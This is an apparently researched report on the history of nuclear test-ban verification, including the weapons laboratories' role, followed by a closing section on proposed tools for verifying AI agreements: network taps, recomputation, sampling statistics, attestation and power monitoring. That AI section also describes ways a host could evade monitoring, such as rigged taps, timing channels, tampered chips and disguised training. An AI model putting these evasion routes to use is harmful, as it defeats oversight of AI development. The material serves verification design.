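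Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls that a KGB officer stood over his team to enforce a ten-minute limit on measurements. By adding "setup and calibration" periods, the team collected 24 minutes of data. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, report 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead and 36 on the empty tube next to it. The spectrum clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and the team estimated that the detector could have identified both from about 4 meters above the warhead. A layer of tungsten inside the tube would have hidden both materials, although inspectors could have checked for shielding.

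The most impressive Soviet detector came from the Kurchatov Institute, a state nuclear research center that Velikhov directed. Helicopters carried its large helium-3 neutron counters past the ship. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and looked for counts well above the background. At about 30 meters, the counters recorded 6.9 extra counts a second in the zone with the missile, against a detection threshold of 2.5. At 76 meters they recorded 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7, a marginal detection. The Soviet Navy had already used the system to look for warheads on American ships in 1978 and 1979.

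| Detector | Who brought it | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable germanium detector | NRDC | 0.7 m | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Neutron counters on helicopters | Kurchatov Institute | About 30 m and 76 m | Located the warhead, only just at 76 m |
| Large gamma-ray detector on a passing ship | Institute of Physics of the Earth | Alongside | Detected radioactivity in the ship's steel, but not the warhead |
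| Truck-mounted gamma-ray telescope | Vernadsky Institute | On shore | Found nothing, though it reportedly worked at 12 m in port |

The other three detectors were portable and added little, because they measured gamma-ray energies less precisely. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a study by American and Soviet scientists, estimated that detectors could find unshielded warheads from tens of meters away. The results supported that estimate over the claim by the director of the Vernadsky Institute that detectors could find warheads from kilometers away.

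The experiment did not persuade Washington to accept verification at sea. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the top US military officer, rejected Cochran's suggestion that both navies store their tactical warheads on shore, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each removed those warheads from surface ships anyway, without a treaty or any joint verification.

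### The Group of Scientific Experts

The seismologists who planned the global network had the most lasting influence of any outsiders. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers from Sweden's defense research establishment, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how their idea for a permanent group won support. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976.

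The group had to specify the stations, the communication links and the data centers that a test ban would need. Its members tried out their design in three worldwide tests:

1. In 1984, stations sent short reports on each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mostly over the telex network of the world's weather services.
2. In 1991, they also sent recordings of the ground motion over faster links, to data centers in Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States.
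3. From 1995 to 2000, a single prototype center in Virginia collected the data. North and Stead report that it received data from more than 200 facilities, including some that monitored sound or radioactivity.

The diplomats who negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had instructions to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute. The treaty organization's own data center in Vienna took over from the prototype in February 2000.

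Weapons scientists also took part. Donald Springer of Livermore attended for years, and Console lists an R. Hagengruber, presumably the future Sandia vice president, in a 1978 group photograph. But both chairmen Console names were Swedish, and the group's scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, was Norwegian.

Ringdal worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian research center that grew out of a 1968 agreement with the United States. Norway's rock transmits seismic waves from Soviet tests well. NORSAR's first seismic array had 22 groups of six short-period seismometers spread across 110 kilometers, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna.

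To use an array of seismometers, analysts shift the recordings so that waves from one direction line up, then add them together. With n instruments, the signal becomes n times larger, but random noise grows only by a factor of √n. In ideal conditions, 132 seismometers improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √132, or about 11.

In 1976 the American sponsor, ARPA, decided to shrink the array. NORSAR's staff responded by working with American scientists to develop a much smaller one. The new array, NORESS, opened in 1985 and concentrated on high-frequency waves from up to 3,000 kilometers away. It became the model for small arrays in many countries. In 2000 the original array became the first of the treaty network's 337 planned facilities to be certified. Norway's work relied on Pentagon money but not on a weapons laboratory's leadership.

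### What outsiders could not supply

Seismologists needed nuclear explosions of known yield to calibrate their estimates. NRDC could buy 20 tons of chemical explosive, but a 100-kiloton nuclear test is 5,000 times larger. By 1990 the yields of at least ten Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk were known, and Cochran told the Senate that seismic estimates were now accurate to about 15 percent. But the US government still classified six of those yields, so outside scientists had to rely mainly on the four that a Soviet journal had published.

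Outsiders also had no warheads to measure. Before the Slava experiment, American academics had calculated warhead radiation using highly simplified models. Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, report two surprises in the real measurement: the warhead's uranium contained very little uranium-238, and there was almost no heavy metal between the uranium and the detector. The laboratories could have checked such assumptions in-house. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1971) had covered warhead radiation, the intrusiveness of inspections and possible countermeasures in a classified report 18 years before the experiment.

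The Slava's warhead was available only because Gorbachev overruled his weapons designers. Yuli Khariton, the longtime scientific head of Arzamas-16, later said he had objected strenuously. In CNDSI's *Interview with Steve Fetter* (2026), Fetter remembers that weapons scientists at the experiment also disapproved.

Their concern was reasonable, because outsiders could not judge what a measurement would reveal to an expert. Fetter's team tried to work out the warhead's design from the spectrum and found that many designs fitted, with anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium. The team concluded that such short measurements would not expose sensitive details, but the Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Cochran later heard that Livermore scientists had searched a library of American warhead designs for the best match to the spectrum and had identified the general type of warhead. He thought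 this did no harm to Soviet security, but someone without access to classified designs could not have known that in advance.

Outsiders also could not approve equipment for secret sites. A university might build an excellent information barrier, but a host government would still ask its own weapons experts whether the device could leak a design. NRDC avoided this problem by keeping its seismometers well outside the test site. On the Slava, the host addressed it by imposing a time limit and assigning a KGB officer.

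Some of these limits came from secrecy, not from any special skill at the laboratories. Once governments released yields or provided a warhead, outside scientists quickly produced useful results. For some purposes, then, a government could have supported verification as well by releasing data as by assigning the work to a weapons laboratory.

### Which tools needed the laboratories

| Tool | Who led | How much it needed the weapons laboratories |
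|---|---|---|
| Seismic networks | Universities, national institutes and the Group of Scientific Experts | Useful, especially for test explosions of known yield |
| Yield estimates from a distance | Outside seismologists, with government analysts | Useful, but the essential contribution was data that governments could have released |
| Yield measurement beside the device | Los Alamos | Indispensable |
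| Satellite sensors for atmospheric tests | Los Alamos and Sandia | Indispensable at first, because few others had measured such explosions up close |
| Tamper-resistant stations and signed data | Sandia | Useful, though academic cryptographers published much of the basic mathematics |
| Instruments for nuclear safeguards | Los Alamos | Very useful, but probably replaceable over time |
| Detecting an unshielded warhead | NRDC and the Kurchatov Institute | Useful, but access to a warhead mattered more |
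| Confirming a warhead without revealing its design | Weapons laboratories, with the zero-knowledge method coming from Princeton | Indispensable |

The laboratories were most needed where an inspector had to get close to a weapon. A test ban monitoring network could have worked without them if governments had released enough data from past tests. But governments would have been less confident that it could identify small or muffled explosions, because seismologists learned much of what they know about these from tests the laboratories carried out.

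Safeguards instruments are the hardest case to judge. Civilian nuclear centers also had plutonium and good physicists, and could probably have built neutron counters. But Los Alamos started early and kept the same specialists on the problem for decades. Without the lab's work, inspectors would probably have relied on chemical analysis for several more years.

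## Did the laboratories speed up test bans or hold them back?

Engineers at the weapons laboratories built seismometers and satellite sensors, while the laboratories' directors advised presidents and senators on whether to stop testing. Until the 1990s, most advised against it. Critics think this advice delayed a complete ban by decades. Defenders reply that the laboratories warned of real problems and then helped to solve them. The evidence varies by episode.

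### Teller and the first moratorium

In June 1957, Teller, Lawrence and a Livermore colleague told President Eisenhower in a 40-minute meeting that further tests would lead to "clean" bombs that produced little fallout. Fallout was the public's main reason for wanting a ban, so the prospect of clean bombs gave the government a reason to keep testing. After visiting Livermore, Senator Henry Jackson said scientists there hoped to make weapons "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite", according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of the historian Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

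Eisenhower suspended American tests in the fall of 1958 anyway. The next year, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories, objected that the pause was holding up work on compact weapons with less fallout. Time reported that Eisenhower overruled them and extended the pause by two months.

Laboratory staff also helped the White House decide whether new tests were needed. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the 16 members of an advisory panel included Teller and Harold Brown of Livermore, and Bradbury and Carson Mark of Los Alamos. They served as individuals, alongside outside physicists such as Hans Bethe. In *A ban on testing*, Teller says he still felt that nobody should give up the knowledge that careful tests could provide.

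Teller's most effective argument concerned verification. The theory of decoupling, which RAND developed at his suggestion, became a serious obstacle in the Geneva talks. But the Sterling test later showed that the effect was real, though weaker than RAND's maximum. If diplomats had signed a treaty without knowing about decoupling, learning of it later could have destroyed confidence in the agreement. A better criticism is that negotiators spent years arguing over a theoretical maximum that no nuclear test had checked.

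*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the testing moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing first, in September 1961. According to a declassified history by ACDA, the US arms control agency, put online in 2025, the Soviet Union had offered three automatic seismic stations and two or three inspections a year by early 1963. The United States and Britain asked for seven of each. Fear of muffled tests made inspections seem more important in Washington, but the Soviet government also saw inspectors as potential spies, so the laboratories were at most one cause of the gap.

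Laboratory leaders disagreed about the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests. Teller urged the Senate to reject it, and Livermore's director, John Foster, stressed its military disadvantages, but Bradbury supported it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Kennedy administration promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, that it would maintain strong laboratories and a vigorous program of underground tests. Between the signing and August 1977, the government announced 297 tests.

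### Carter's attempt at a complete ban

President Carter took office in 1977 wanting to end all nuclear tests. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, opposed this in letters to a congressman that April. Their letters are in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing that September on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

Agnew told the senators that he would advise Carter to defer even the 150-kiloton limit until the Soviet Union agreed to meaningful cuts in missiles and conventional forces. His advice did not depend on verification, since he thought the United States could detect tests well above the limit. Agnew, who had flown on the Hiroshima mission, took the weapons seriously and suggested that world leaders should have to watch a multimegaton explosion every five years.

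Claiborne Pell, who chaired the hearing, asked how much of the laboratories' work would end if testing stopped. Agnew said weapons made up just under half of the work at Los Alamos, and 20 to 33 percent of that weapons work was directly connected with tests. That is roughly 10 to 17 percent of the laboratory's total work. He added that closer surveillance of old warheads might use up the savings. Testing took a larger share of the national weapons budget, about $221 million of the $546 million in operating costs for fiscal 1977, but the testing figure included field operations in Nevada.

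The laboratories therefore had less to lose at first than their critics might have expected. Their directors were more worried about a gradual loss of skill. Batzel wrote that experts who never face experimental results end up "unable to recognize that they are becoming incompetent". Jobs mattered too. According to the June 1978 issue of the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Public Interest Report*, about 6,000 of the 20,000 people in the town of Los Alamos worked at the laboratory.

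The laboratory directors' opinion carried weight in the White House. At a meeting on May 2, 1978, General David Jones, acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, opposed a ban because he doubted that verification was adequate and because the directors had said they could not maintain enough confidence in the stockpile without tests. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, everyone else at the meeting could support a treaty of fixed length. Carter had wanted a treaty of indefinite length, but later that month he settled on five years.

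Agnew and Batzel met Carter on June 15 and objected to a five-year ban on all tests, according to the October issue of the *F.A.S. Public Interest Report*. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010) describes a wider campaign, in which the directors joined Energy Secretary James Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs in complaining that Carter had left them out of the decision on a five-year ban. They got the proposed term cut to three years and won an exception for small nuclear experiments. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance argued for limiting these experiments to yields of a few pounds, because Washington would not want other countries to conduct larger ones.

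The documents only partly support Agnew, who later took credit for turning Carter around. The laboratory directors probably delayed the talks and made the treaty less attractive to other countries, but they did not defeat it alone. In September 1978, Carter was still inclined to conclude a three-year treaty at the same time as SALT II, an agreement to limit long-range missiles and bombers. Schlesinger and Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, feared that a fight over the test ban would endanger SALT II in the Senate. Relations with Moscow then got worse. Herbert York, Livermore's first director and later Carter's test ban negotiator, said that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan "all was lost".

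The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) shows that the Chiefs had opposed a test ban in March 1977, partly because of its possible effect on military capabilities. The federation therefore gave the laboratories too large a role when it also reported that one laboratory had felt obliged to tell the Chiefs it would resist a complete ban that they were ready to accept.

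The laboratories' equipment made one objection to a test ban easier to answer. Some officials wanted to keep testing until a network of seismic stations was running inside the Soviet Union, which they thought might take four years. Sandia was already developing unattended stations for such a network. At a White House meeting on June 12, 1978, officials agreed to propose 12 to 15 stations. They saw no need to delay the treaty because they thought the basic network could be in place within two years, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. By September, Soviet negotiators were moving toward the American position on the stations.

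### The reliability objection

Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* describes a shift in the debate under Carter from verification to whether American warheads would remain reliable. Better seismology was probably one reason. Batzel conceded in 1977 that the United States could verify a ban down to a few kilotons if the Soviet Union tested in hard rock and didn't try to hide the tests. Agnew wrote that secret tests below 5 or 10 kilotons would in themselves have little military importance. But verification technology could not resolve the reliability objection, because it would apply even if both countries complied perfectly.

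The directors argued that warheads contain reactive materials that corrode and change over about 20 years. Engineers then have to rebuild the warheads, but some of the original materials may be unavailable, and new safety rules may forbid the old methods. The rebuilt warhead would differ slightly from the one the laboratory tested, and small differences can have large effects. Eventually, nobody at the laboratory would have the experience to judge whether a change mattered.

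Bradbury, Mark and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised Los Alamos since 1950, disagreed. In August 1978 they wrote to Carter that inspectors already found nearly all problems by taking warheads apart, and that solving one had almost never required a nuclear test. They listed three remedies:

1. Rebuild the part exactly as before.
2. Make a minor change, such as a new protective coating, after experienced people have reviewed it.
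3. Replace the nuclear explosive with another design that has already passed its tests.

If safety rules prohibited an old material, the few workers who needed it could wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The government could also stockpile commercial materials before they went off the market.

Donald Kerr, a senior Energy Department official who became director of Los Alamos the following year, replied that people under pressure would sometimes accept new designs or badly reasoned changes. Batzel had similarly written that, in practice, engineers always change something. Both camps therefore agreed that unnecessary changes were the main danger, but disagreed about whether the laboratories could stop making them. Bradbury and his co-authors admitted they had found improving warheads "interesting and useful", but thought the country could do without it.

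The serving directors knew the current warheads best, but a ban would take away their laboratories' most important tool. Bradbury and Mark had retired and had less at stake. Ray Kidder, a physicist still working at Livermore, also dissented, making a similar case to Congress in 1987.

The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the ban, argued that a little doubt about warhead reliability might even make war less likely. A country planning a surprise attack needs almost all of its warheads to work, whereas a country trying to deter an attack only needs its enemy to believe that enough of them will.

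### CORRTEX and the delay in ratification

Critics of the laboratories could also point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which was ratified 16 years after it was signed. The Reagan administration's demand for CORRTEX, a Los Alamos device, became a major obstacle to ratification, but only from 1983, and Carter had set the treaty aside years earlier.

Laboratory leaders had not said that the treaty needed a more precise instrument. Batzel told the Senate in 1977 that estimating yields from a distance was "inherently uncertain", but that the treaty's verification provisions would generally protect American interests. He would have liked a more precise method but knew of no practical one. Once Los Alamos had an improved cable system, the administration treated seismic estimates as inadequate. A better instrument can therefore delay an agreement by raising the standard of proof, even if its builders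 don't intend it to. In this case, both countries were already observing the limit.

### Stockpile stewardship as a bargain

Congress changed the laboratories' position in 1992 by imposing a nine-month pause in testing and restricting the tests that could follow. In an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016), a US negotiator explains that the law effectively required the administration to complete a test ban treaty by September 30, 1996. After that date, the United States would stop testing unless another country tested.

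President Clinton extended the testing pause in July 1993 and asked for another way to maintain confidence in the weapons. Victor Reis, the Energy Department's senior weapons official, led a team with two members from each of the three laboratories. They proposed what became known as stockpile stewardship, in which scientists would study how warheads age, simulate their explosions on computers, and check the simulations with experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

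Each laboratory would get a major new facility: a giant laser at Livermore, a machine to X-ray imploding mock warheads at Los Alamos, and a center for microelectronics at Sandia. Within ten years, the program would also need computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reports that the team expected all this to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing program.

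In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He said the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent without tests. In 1978, by contrast, the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department had argued for experiments of 3 to 5 kilotons. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on the conditions that the government would maintain modern laboratories and the ability to resume testing, and would be prepared to leave the treaty if it could no longer certify an essential type of weapon.

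This was a bargain in that the laboratories kept their funding and the president gained their support. But the directors had little chance of saving the old testing program, because Congress had already set a date to end it. Stewardship also addressed Batzel's 1977 complaint by giving designers experimental results to check their judgment against.

The program's technical record has been good. Livermore and Los Alamos estimated in 2006 that most plutonium cores would last at least 85 years. Reis and colleagues admit that scientists still lacked complete data in 2016 on how old plutonium behaves during an implosion. The program's architects are not neutral judges of it, but the United States has kept its arsenal for more than 30 years without a nuclear test.

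### The Senate in 1999 and 2010

The stewardship program was still new when the Senate considered the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, three former senior national security officials, wrote that it was not mature enough to replace testing. Reis and colleagues concede that such doubts were arguably justified at the time.

The directors did little to remove them. C. Paul Robinson, who had been the chief US negotiator during the Joint Verification Experiment and now ran Sandia, told senators that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. Burr calls the laboratories' support "lukewarm" at best. The Senate voted 48 to 51, leaving the treaty 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. A warmer endorsement from the directors would probably not have been enough, because Republican opponents had forced the vote before the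 administration had made a serious case.

The directors were more helpful over New START, which limited deployed weapons but did not restrict the laboratories' work. In July 2010 all three testified that the treaty would not stop them from keeping the stockpile safe and reliable, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *National Labs* (2010). They also used the hearings to ask for steady funding. The administration had proposed a 13 percent budget increase for the agency that oversees the laboratories, after several years of decline. George Miller, who had helped design stewardship in 1993 and now ran Livermore, called the budget a "step in the right direction".

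Zupo (2025), in *Eternal Hunger*, an article in an undergraduate research journal, argues that Livermore's need for resources led to a bargain in which ratification brought full rearmament. The timing of the money makes a political bargain plausible. But Zupo does not apply the usual tests of causation, and senators from both parties had their own reasons to want the spending. Not everyone from the laboratories supported the administration's plans, and ten former directors had written to criticize its preference for refurbishing old warheads over replacing them. The serving directors were more willing than these former directors to accept limits in 2010, whereas in 1978 the retired director had been less worried than his successor about a future without tests.

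### The Soviet laboratories

Soviet designers did not testify in public, so there is less evidence about them, but at least one took a serious risk to oppose testing. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, the leading thermonuclear designer at Arzamas-16, objected to Khrushchev's decision to resume tests, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The next year Sakharov urged Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the laboratories, to support a ban on all tests except those underground.

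From August 1985 to February 1987, Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing while the United States continued. Slavsky's ministry still opposed monitoring agreements, and Slavsky probably signed the memo that let American seismologists in only because he was ordered to. The weapons designer Viktor Mikhaylov was still arguing in Pravda for tests in 1990.

Soviet designers could not appeal a leader's decision to a body like the US Senate, so Khrushchev could ignore a designer who wanted to stop testing, and Gorbachev designers who wanted to continue.

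### Building, judging and advising

The American laboratories built verification tools for arms control, judged whether those tools were good enough, and advised on whether to sign treaties. Livermore was open about combining these roles. *Laboratory and arms control*, by May, Brown and colleagues, calls arms control an integral part of the laboratory's mission and explains that its staff often joined or advised US delegations. Michael May, a former Livermore director, had opposed a complete test ban in 1978.

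Building tools involved the least conflict of interest, because outsiders could usually see whether a sensor worked. But the choice of what to build still mattered, because CORRTEX was useful only while tests continued, whereas Sandia's unattended stations could help a government verify that testing had stopped.

Judging the tools involved more conflict, but other experts could check much of the work. In 1977 the government planned to let laboratory staff measure Soviet explosions for engineering projects, such as digging canals, and analyze the results. Other agencies would then analyze the same data independently, and separate organizations would decide whether the Soviet Union had complied. Later evidence also allows a check on some of the judgments that Agnew and Batzel gave Congress that year:

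| What the directors said in 1977 | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| If nobody tried to hide tests in hard rock, the United States could verify a ban down to a few kilotons (Batzel) or 5 to 10 kilotons (Agnew) | The Federation of American Scientists, which supported a ban, also said a few kilotons |
| Evasion could hide an occasional test of up to tens of kilotons (Batzel) | In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found muffling not credible above 10 kilotons |
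| With enough money, the stockpile would last at least ten years without tests (Agnew) | It has lasted more than 30, with tools that did not exist in 1977 |
| Without tests, the country would lose its ability to design weapons within a few years (Agnew) | Still hard to judge, because nobody has tested a new American design since 1992 |

The clearest errors made a ban look riskier than it was. But laboratory experts did not always favor their employers' interests. Livermore's Milo Nordyke, for example, contradicted the Reagan administration's charge of Soviet cheating in 1987.

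Most of the conflict arose in advice on whether to sign. That advice depended on how much uncertainty the country should accept and what it would gain in return, and warhead designers had no special expertise in either. When the federation's director asked whether closing the Soviet weapons laboratories would be a benefit of a ban, Agnew said "not much" and the head of his weapons program said no. Agnew also demanded cuts in conventional forces, which had nothing to do with nuclear physics.

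The reliability objection was hard to challenge because it mixed technical judgment with policy advice and rested on secret data. Pell could question Agnew but could not check his answers. By 2010 the Senate had better technical advice. The chairman of JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government and can study classified weapons data, testified alongside the three laboratory directors. JASON had already concluded that, with proper care, the warheads could last for decades.

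## What tools exist for verifying AI agreements, and who is building them?

No treaty yet limits how states or companies develop advanced AI. Engineers who want to verify a future treaty have to guess which rules will need checking, much as the Sandia team did when it built a factory-gate monitor before negotiators asked for it. Most work on compute verification, which means checking claims about how a data center's operator has used its AI chips.

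### What an agreement might restrict

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it responds to a request. Training means adjusting the weights, usually on thousands of chips working together. Inference means using a trained model to answer requests.

A satellite can photograph a large data center and its power supply, but the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a more capable model, and the picture won't show which they are doing. An inspector would need evidence from inside the building, where the operator has secrets to protect. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run the model, and the network traffic contains customers' private data.

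Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by a British hardware engineering firm, gives examples of claims that operators might have to prove. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists some possible treaty rules in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Together they suggest several things to check:

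| Possible rule | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|
| A data center may run models but not train them | Whether any of its chips have done training |
| A data center may run only approved models | Which model produced each output |
| A company may train a model only with agreed code and data | Whether repeating part of the training gives the same result |
| Nobody may use AI for banned purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns | What users asked for and how the model responded |
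| Models must reason in text that people can monitor | Whether the model really depends on that text to do its work |

A simpler agreement might limit only the total computing used for training. Cankaya thinks such totals would provide too little information to check rules like these, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. The paper asks readers whether this goal is too ambitious.

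### Checks on a company and checks between states

A government checking a company on its territory can demand documents, question employees and impose fines. It can usually also trust the company's chips, since they came from a manufacturer that had no reason to help the company cheat. An outside auditor has less power but can work similarly if the company cooperates.

Checks between rival states are much harder. Cankaya assumes that the host is a government working with all its companies. The inspector may be another such alliance, and may want to steal the host's weights, code and training data. Both have the best hackers in the world, and neither will rely on a chip that the other could have altered.

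Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats the two problems separately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks some steps may be much harder than others, and mentions the challenge of verifying compliance only for the third. Most commitments developers have made so far belong to the first step, while the most elaborate verification equipment is meant for the third.

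### Network taps and recomputation

Cankaya's design is a working draft, published to attract criticism. It would use equipment that engineers could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, because new AI chips take years to develop. The basic procedure has seven steps:

1. The host divides its chips into units and gives each unit a monitored connection to the outside. For inference, a unit can be as small as a few hundred chips.
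2. A glass splitter in the connection copies the light signal to a simple device called a network tap. The tap calculates a short code, or hash, for each group of data packets.
3. The hashes leave the building, but the traffic does not. Both sides store the hashes.
4. The host keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest declaring what each stretch of it was. An entry might state that certain hashes cover the answer to a particular request.
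5. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The host has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers inside the data center, along with the details needed to repeat the work.
6. The host, the inspector and a third party have each supplied at least one of these computers. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the declared model on the same request, and compares the result with the original.
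7. The computers also check whether the work followed the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list. They compare their verdicts and release a short answer to both sides.

Suppose the host secretly runs an unapproved model and declares that an approved one did the work. The inspector already holds hashes of the unapproved model's outgoing traffic. If the inspector picks one to check, the host can supply the real traffic, but the approved model will produce a different answer when the computers repeat the request. If the host instead invents traffic that fits the approved model, it won't match the hash.

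| What happens during a check | What follows |
|---|---|
| The host can't supply the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match the hash | The host has failed the check |
| The repeated work gives a different result | Investigators look for a false declaration or a technical fault |
| The computers reach different verdicts | No verdict leaves the building, and both sides investigate |

The sealed computers act as an information barrier. To check that the tap sends out only hashes, the host receives a copy of the tap's output and recalculates every hash. A rigged tap could still send information by varying the timing of its messages, which Simmons's signature methods also did not prevent. To stop this, the host's own equipment receives the hashes and forwards them at different times. The inspector also gets a copy of that signal and can confirm that the host passed on every hash unchanged.

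A computer in the sealed group could still leak one bit of information to the inspector if it were rigged to give a wrong verdict, because the wrong verdict would block the release. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before someone investigates.

Nuclear experience is the main reason for this complexity. Cankaya notes that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One published attack changes the chemical treatment of a few transistors during manufacture. It adds no parts, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. In this design, both sides have to trust only physical components that experts can inspect, such as glass splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures.

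### Problems with recomputation

Repeating a calculation on different chips can give a slightly different result even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips do billions of such additions and may split up the work differently each time. Researchers have dealt with this by fixing the order of operations. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that got identical results from several types of Nvidia chip.

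The chips that repeat the work are also too complex to inspect fully. In the design, a small, simple computer sends them the request but withholds the answer the host claims to have produced, then compares the two answers itself. This prevents any hidden circuits in the chips from copying the host's answer.

Training is harder to check than inference because thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The inspector would have to treat the whole group as a single unit or tap internal links that carry far more data. Even for inference, the cost of the taps is hard to estimate because it depends on how much traffic real AI data centers send and receive, and Cankaya lists the makeup of that traffic as an open question. AI developers and cloud companies have this information, just as the weapons laboratories had the yields of their own tests.

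Stock exchanges already use similar hardware to tap their networks and keep legal records. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices for this in Frankfurt. But those devices don't have to resist a hostile government. The verification design also needs guards, cameras and random inspections, because someone with access to the building could rewire a tap. Cankaya thinks that to be politically acceptable, the whole system must cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. No full-scale system exists to test whether these targets can be met.

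### How many checks are enough

Repeating all of a data center's work would take about as much computing as the original, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a fraction f of the declared workloads are false and the inspector makes n checks, the chance of finding at least one false workload is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the declared workloads are false, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of catching the host. The size of the data center hardly matters, since 300 checks work as well on a billion workloads as on a million.

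| Share of workloads that are false | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 percent | About 300 |
| 0.1 percent | 26 percent | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 3 percent | About 30,000 |

A host that cheats on a small scale is harder to catch, but the inspector can keep checking. At 300 checks a month, a host that falsifies 0.1 percent of its workloads has about a 97 percent chance of being caught within a year. The inspector can also recheck old hashes with better software, so a host that escapes detection now could still be caught later.

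An inspector can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss is greater than the expected gain. If a state's loss from exposure would be ten times what it hoped to gain, a detection chance of just over 10 percent is enough in theory.

The formula assumes that a check always recognizes a false workload. If it recognizes only half of them, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent. More seriously, the sample includes only work that passed through a tap, so other methods would have to find chips in an undeclared building. Amodo expects states to combine the technical tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

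False alarms are another problem. Cankaya expects a mature system to screen millions of workloads a day. If technical faults made one in 10,000 checks of compliant workloads fail, a million checks a day would produce 100 false alarms. The agreement would soon collapse if a state treated every alarm as a violation, but dismissing them all would let cheats blame their violations on technical faults. The two sides would need to test the system beforehand to learn its typical faults, and agree on how to investigate alarms that those faults don't explain.

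They would also have to decide how much cheating matters. Nuclear inspectors use the significant quantity, 8 kilograms for plutonium, to help plan their work. Cankaya leaves open what scale of secret training or inference would matter, so nobody yet knows which row of the table an AI inspector should aim for.

### Other ways to check a data center

On-chip attestation is the most commercially developed alternative. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the software it is running, much as Sandia's seismic stations signed their readings. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has offered this since its 2022 H100 chip, mainly so that customers can rent machines without exposing their data to the machines' owner. Attestation could help an auditor check a company, but it is much weaker between rival states because the inspector has to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya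 doubts that companies could protect their chips from foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

Power monitoring could show whether chips are training a model or answering requests. Chips that train a model together tend to calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips that answer separate requests usually follow a less regular pattern. A meter outside the servers could record the difference without access to the data being processed, but a host might disguise training by running meaningless calculations when power use would otherwise fall. Amodo lists power analysis among its research projects, so the method is at an early stage.

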